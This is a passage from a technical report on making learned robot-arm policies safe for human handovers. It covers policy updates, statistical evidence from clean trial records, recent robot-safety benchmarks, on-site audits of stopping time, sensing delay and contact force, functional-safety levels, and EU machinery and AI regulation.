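| Sensible behaviour after a stop | Yes, if the same filter runs with the same delays | Stops caused by movements missing from the recordings |
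| Timing and place of the handover | A starting point | Adjustment to how workers actually reach |
| Stiffness while both hold the part | Tests with a range of modelled hands | Trials at low energy with relaxed and tense grips |
| Size of the predicted region around a hand | A rough estimate | Calibration under the policy in use |
| How much workers change when the policy does | Little | Small, deliberate changes in the arm's speed |

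### Updating the policy after deployment

People respond to how the robot moves, so a policy update can invalidate the data used to set a safety constraint. For example, if a safety radius around the predicted hand position covered 95% of handovers with a slow arm, it may cover fewer once a new policy moves the arm faster.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, enlarge the radius before each update to allow for this. They assume that a limited change in the robot's commands causes at most a proportional change in the person's path, with a factor β. If $q_j$ is the radius measured under the current policy $\pi_j$, the radius for the next policy has to satisfy

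$$
r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\, \lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert ,
$$

where the last term is the largest change in any command. For example, if the measured radius is 0.28 metres, β is 0.5 metres per metre per second, and the new policy changes the speed by at most 0.2 metres per second, the new radius must be at least 0.38 metres. Once the robot has collected enough data under the new policy, the designer can replace this figure with a measured one, which may be smaller. Because the new policy itself depends on the radius, the paper also gives conditions under which both settle down.

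The method needs an initial safe radius and a lot of data. To cover 95% of handovers with 99% confidence in the calibration, it needs more than 920 recorded handovers under each policy. For 99% coverage it needs about 23,000, or 23 days at a thousand handovers a day, and for 99.99% about 230 million. The case studies involve a quadcopter and a car with a pedestrian. The robot plans its whole sequence of commands in advance, so a handover policy that responds to the worker's hand at every step would need an extension of the method.

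The factor β is the weakest part of the argument when applied to a workstation. Data sheets do not list it, and a worker's reaction need not be proportional to the change in the robot's motion, since even a slightly faster approach may make them flinch. The rule also covers only changes caused by a policy update. If workers grow careless over several months with the same policy, the radius can become too small.

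SARA shield's guarantee is easier to keep after a policy update because its proof doesn't refer to the policy. The designer can install a new policy without repeating the proof, as long as the shield stays the same and the workers' behaviour stays within its assumptions. A new policy could still break those assumptions. For example, if it holds parts loosely, workers could lunge for them faster than the shield assumes.

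For the workstation, this suggests the following order for an update:

1. Keep the policy fixed while the arm works with people, and record their movements and every intervention by the filter.
2. Retrain in simulation with the new recordings and the same filter.
3. Replay recorded situations to the old and new policies, and reject the update if any command changes by more than a set amount.
4. Enlarge any radius that depends on predicted behaviour before the new policy runs.
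5. Reduce the radius only after collecting enough handovers under the new policy, and repeat the calibration at intervals even if the policy stays the same.

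## Testing whether the conditions hold on the real robot

A developer may call a learned controller safe around people based on a mathematical proof, a count of violations in simulation, or measurements from a real robot arm. Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, and the workstation needs all three.

### Proofs, simulation counts and measurements

A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those that nobody thought to test. SARA shield's proof, for example, holds for any path that the worker's hand takes below 1.6 metres per second. It doesn't show that real hands stay below that speed. But if the proof is correct, a violation can happen only when at least one assumption fails, so

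$$
P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}) .
$$

Engineers can then measure, for instance, how often the arm takes longer to stop than the proof assumes. The shield depends on eight assumptions. If their total failure rate is to stay below one in a million handovers, each assumption could fail in at most one handover in eight million.

A simulation can count violations over far more handovers than a laboratory can run. Three million handovers of five seconds each would take 174 days on one simulator running at normal speed, or about four hours on a thousand of them. The result applies only to the simulated people and physics, so simulation is more useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a policy than for showing that the conditions hold on the real robot.

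Physical measurement can show that the model is wrong. Kirschner and colleagues, for example, measured 427 newtons from a robot arm moving at a speed calculated to keep the force to 280. However, measurement is slow and covers few situations. Researchers also cannot test harmful impacts on volunteers, so a measuring device has to take the person's place.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every handover breaks a limit with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ handovers without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

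$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .
$$

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate per trial |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 360 | 0.83% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The 360 real trials of ContactRL are therefore compatible with a violation rate of 0.83%, which would mean about eight violations a day at a thousand handovers a day. At that pace, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3,000 days without a violation, or 12 years of 250 working days. If one violation occurs, the number of handovers required rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. If the developers then change the policy, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

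Recording the force in each trial is more informative than counting violations, because contacts of 5 and 49 newtons both fall within a 50-newton limit. All the forces in the ContactRL trials stayed below 10 newtons, which is encouraging, but estimating the chance of a 50-newton contact from them requires an assumption about how quickly large forces become rare. A lost camera image, for example, could cause a hard contact that the usual spread of forces does little to predict.

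### Repeated trials with the same people

The formula requires independent trials, but 12 people supplied all 360, an average of 30 each. Someone who holds their palm still in the first trial will probably do so in the next 29, so those trials partly repeat the same information. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} ,
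$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. This gives only a rough correction for rare events, but it shows the size of the problem. With ρ at 0.1, the 360 trials are worth about 92, and the upper bound rises from 0.83% to 3.2%. If the outcome depends entirely on the person, they are worth 12 and the bound is 22%. A record without violations cannot reveal ρ, so the designer has to assume a value.

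Suppose one worker in ten habitually reaches under the gripper. The chance that 12 randomly chosen participants include no such person is 28%, and more trials with the same 12 would not change that. With 29 participants, the chance falls below 5%. A fixed number of trials is therefore better divided among more people. Some participants should return after several weeks, when they have become used to the arm.

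### What evaluations in 2026 measured

Many tests of learned manipulation policies record only whether the robot completed the task. Balaji and colleagues also recorded damage when they tested GR00T, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motions. They ran it in simulated households without training it further.

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed without damage |
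|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Switch on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Switch on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Light wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

The paper mentions 30 episodes per task, but its percentages fit 25. If there were 25, the robot opened the microwave door 23 times and caused damage in 22 of those episodes. One undamaged success in 25 is compatible with a true undamaged success rate of up to 20%, which would still be poor.

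The same group tested two other policies on a real Franka Panda, which had to shelve a cereal box among fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. One policy had learned from demonstrations recorded without any display of damage. For the other, the researchers had removed every demonstration in which an object lost more than 5% of its simulated health. Each policy made 20 attempts. The first completed the task in 14 and behaved unsafely in 15, while the second completed it in 15 and behaved unsafely in 3. The difference in unsafe behaviour is too large to be due to chance, but 3 in 20 is compatible with any rate from 3% to 38%. The researchers judged damage by observation, so they could have missed a hard push that left no trace.

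*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a learned monitor to existing policies of the same general type as GR00T. The monitor estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it may occur. A second network then lets the robot continue, saves the current joint position as a safe waypoint, or returns the arm to a waypoint saved earlier. In 384 simulated runs with the OpenVLA-OFT policy, the share with a collision, a stuck arm or uncontrolled motion fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. On a real two-armed robot, hazards fell by about 78% on average across three tasks with 25 runs each.

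The monitor makes hazards rarer, but it should not be a person's only protection. It produces a decision about once a second, and a hand can travel 1.6 metres in that time. Lou and colleagues state that a safe waypoint is only a position with a low predicted risk, not a formal certificate. Returning to that waypoint could also move the arm into someone who has since stepped behind it.

Beaudin and colleagues tested their filter, X-Safe, on a real seven-joint xArm7 with a cylinder in its usual path. Without the filter, the arm hit the cylinder in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52% of them. With the filter, the arm had no collisions in 25 runs, but its success rate fell to 44% and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In some failures, the policy kept driving the arm towards the cylinder while the filter's fallback drove it away. Zero collisions in 25 runs gives a one-sided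 95% upper bound of 11% on the collision rate, which is still far too high for a robot working next to a person.

None of these experiments shows how safe a person within the robot's reach would be. They measured damage, collisions and dropped objects, and the rates of these events cannot be converted into injury rates. The SAGE trials included a person, but Li and colleagues did not report the forces on that person.

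### Auditing the assumptions at the workstation

Published tests provide little information about a particular worker and arm, so the designer has to check the assumptions on site. ISO treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine, so the values on the arm's data sheet are only a starting point for the finished workstation.

#### Stopping time

The engineer triggers stops at the highest permitted speed, with the heaviest part in the gripper and the arm in its least favourable postures. A power cut needs its own test, because the brakes then have to stop the arm without the motors. The filter should use the longest stopping time measured, plus a margin.

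The separation distance of 1.06 metres is based on the arm taking 0.3 seconds to brake from 1.0 metre per second. If braking takes 0.4 seconds with a 3-kilogram part, the most a Panda can carry, the worker can cover another 0.16 metres and the arm another 0.05, so the distance has to increase to 1.27 metres.

#### Tracking error

The joint sensors show how closely the joints follow the plan, but not whether a link bends or the gripper is loose. An external tracking system can measure the gripper's position directly. If the shield relies on an 11-centimetre gap between gripper and table, a 2-centimetre error could leave a real gap of 9 centimetres, narrow enough to clamp a forearm 10 centimetres thick. The shield would then allow up to 1.28 joules, the limit for free contact, when the limit for a clamped forearm is 0.32 joules.

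#### Sensing delay

Bricher and Müller measured the total delay from camera to arm by flashing a lamp and timing the robot's response. Time stamps on the images would miss any delay before the camera attaches them. If the true delay is 0.15 seconds longer than assumed, the hand may be 24 centimetres closer than the filter calculates. The test should run with the computer fully loaded and many people in view, since delays are likely to be longest then.

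#### Effective mass

To measure effective mass, the engineer can drive the arm at a known speed $v$ into a fixed spring of known stiffness $k$. If $F$ is the peak force, the spring model gives

$$
m = \frac{F^2}{k v^2} .
$$

At 0.25 metres per second and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the assumed mass of 5.545 kilograms should produce a force of 161 newtons. A measured force of 200 newtons would imply an apparent mass of 8.5 kilograms. This apparent mass includes the effect of the motors' push before the controller reacts, which the inertia formula leaves out. It is therefore more useful for setting a speed limit, but only near the speed and posture of the test.

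A heavier part has a similar effect. With 3 kilograms in the gripper, the half-mass rule gives an effective mass of 8.545 kilograms, which lowers the speed limit for a trapped forearm from 0.34 to 0.27 metres per second. If the controller still assumes an empty gripper, it allows the higher speed, and the predicted force is 199 newtons instead of 160.

#### Contact force and pressure

The measuring device needs a spring and a soft cover that match the body part, a force sensor underneath, and a pressure-sensitive film or sensor array on top. It can be bolted to the table to represent clamped contact, but it must be able to recoil to represent free contact. In the spring model, the peak comes about 10 milliseconds after first touch, so a sensor that takes 100 readings a second may miss it. At least 1,000 readings a second would be more sensible.

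Calibration shows how far the readings may be off. With an uncertainty of 5%, the true force behind a reading of 140 newtons could be 147 newtons, so if the limit is 140, the engineer should accept readings of at most about 133.

A contact can pass the force test and still fail the pressure test. For example, a contact of 100 newtons is well within the forearm's force limit but exceeds the pressure limit if only half a square centimetre of a bracket's corner touches the skin.

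The tests should cover the places where the arm could strike or trap the worker, and they should run the arm at the highest speed the filter permits there. A policy that stays below that speed during the tests may still reach it a month later.

#### Responses to a wrong value

| Measured quantity | Formal condition that fails if the value is wrong | What the robot should do when it notices |
|---|---|---|
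| Stopping time | Separation distance; the failsafe trajectory ends later than the check assumed | Complete the stop, then stay at reduced speed until a new test |
| Tracking error | The robot's reachable set; the test for gaps that could trap someone | Brake at once and wait for an inspection |
| Sensing delay | The person's reachable set, and with it the separation distance | Enlarge the reachable set from the last valid image, and stop before it reaches the arm |
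| Effective mass | Speed and energy limits for contact | Stay clear of the worker, put the part down and use the limit for the heaviest load |
| Contact force or pressure | The contact limit for that body part | Yield or back away to release the body part, then stop until someone has repeated the measurement |

The robot can detect some of these errors by itself. It can compare planned and measured joint positions in every control cycle, and it can check a part's weight by lifting it slightly from the tray. It cannot measure the pressure under a sharp corner or detect a delay inside the camera, so those values need regular testing.

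The audit should also test the assumption that the worker's hand moves no faster than 1.6 metres per second. The cameras can log how often a hand exceeds that speed and in what situations. If it happens every day when parts slip, the assumption is wrong for this workstation, and the designer should either raise the assumed speed or stop the parts from slipping.

### Functional safety

Functional safety deals with how reliably a control system carries out the functions that protect people. At the workstation, one such function is to stop the arm before a hand can reach it at crossing speed. A risk assessment determines how reliable the function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades reliability in five performance levels:

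| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A dangerous failure leaves the person without protection, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Showing level d by observation alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous operation. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, the use of redundant channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They must also follow rules for designing and testing the software.

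This calculation doesn't work well for a neural network, which can fail on an unfamiliar image even though every component is working. Running a second copy as a backup doesn't help, because both copies make the same mistake.

The required failure rates are also far lower than learned policies have demonstrated. Suppose the policy itself is the safety function and presses too hard in 0.2% of handovers, as ContactRL did in simulation. At 125 handovers an hour, it would fail once every four hours on average, a rate 250,000 times the upper limit for level d. Even one failure per million handovers would be 125 times that limit.

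#### The case for a separate filter

If a filter is the safety function, the reliability calculation covers the filter, its sensors and the brakes, so the designer can retrain the policy without repeating the calculation. Engineers can also test the filter with commands much worse than the policy's own. Beaudin and colleagues had an operator deliberately steer the arm towards obstacles, and the filter kept moving the arm away. At the workstation, a test program could command full speed towards the measuring device. If the force stays within its limit, the result doesn't depend on the policy giving safe commands.

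A good policy adds protection even when a filter is in place, because the filter can fail. Suppose it fails without warning at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a test at the start of each eight-hour shift finds the fault. Once the filter has failed, a policy that proposes a harmful contact every four hours on average has a 57% chance of causing one before the next test. If the policy proposes one every 400 hours, the chance is about 1%.

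#### The case against relying on it

One objection is that the shield still depends on learning, because it needs the position of the worker's hands, and at the workstation a neural network finds them in the camera images. If the policy uses the same camera, a part that hides a hand can cause errors in both the policy and the shield at once. A laser scanner that feeds only the shield would reduce this risk, though it cannot tell a hand from a face.

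The filter also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. For example, it may let the arm tip hot coffee over a worker's lap if the contact energies stay within safe limits. A learned monitor might recognise the tilting cup.

Filters also reduce performance. On the xArm7, the filter lowered the success rate and nearly doubled the time needed, and a filter that keeps interrupting work gives people a reason to switch it off. Some filters are also far more complex than a light curtain. SARA shield, for example, calculates reachable sets for the whole arm and body 167 times a second.

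The separation still seems right for contact with the arm, because without it we would have to certify a network whose failure rate nobody can establish. A learned monitor can run alongside the filter and trigger additional stops, provided it can never cancel one. The learned perception that the filter depends on is a harder problem.

### What the standard and the law require

ISO lists clearer functional-safety requirements among the main changes in ISO 10218-2:2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports the same emphasis for both parts of the standard. Part 2 has a normative annex on the performance of safety functions and refers to ISO 13849-1 and to IEC 62061, which grades reliability in a similar way. The contents list of Part 2 has headings for fault detection and for validating biomechanical limits. None of its headings mentions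 AI or machine learning, and its normative references include no standard on either. A learned safety function therefore appears to face the same reliability requirements as any other.

ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program, which supports treating a retrained policy as a change to the application. Part 2 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 for approach speeds. When a reference is dated, only the cited edition applies, so designers shouldn't assume that the 2024 edition's rules apply instead.

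Compliance with an ISO standard is voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. That date has changed only once. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, a corrigendum in July 2023 corrected it from 14 January.

The Regulation already has rules for learning systems in Annex III. The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A policy that keeps learning at the workstation could therefore adjust its timing, but not the filter's energy limits.

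Part A of Annex I covers safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour to ensure safety functions. The Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains that products in Part A always require third-party assessment. Manufacturers that follow a suitable harmonised standard may assess Part B products themselves. "Self-evolving" clearly describes a network that continues to learn in use. It is less clear whether the term covers a network whose parameters are fixed before delivery, so a manufacturer should settle that question early.

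A second set of requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime and into the Machinery Regulation. The amendments, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, require the European Commission to add rules that reflect the AI Act's on matters such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show conformity. The amendments do not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself.

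According to the Omnibus, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not count. The Department for the Economy adds in its paper that AI can also qualify if its failure could endanger health and safety. It also says that the high-risk rules cover only machinery in the categories subject to third-party assessment. The British government expects that few machines currently meet these conditions.

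At the workstation, a policy that only moves parts counts as automation, but the manufacturer has to show that the filter makes the policy's failures harmless. The network that locates the worker's hands for the filter is much more likely to count as a safety component. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational-risk body, gives vision systems that detect people as an example of AI that affects safety. It also cautions that the effect of the new rules will depend on what the Commission writes into them.
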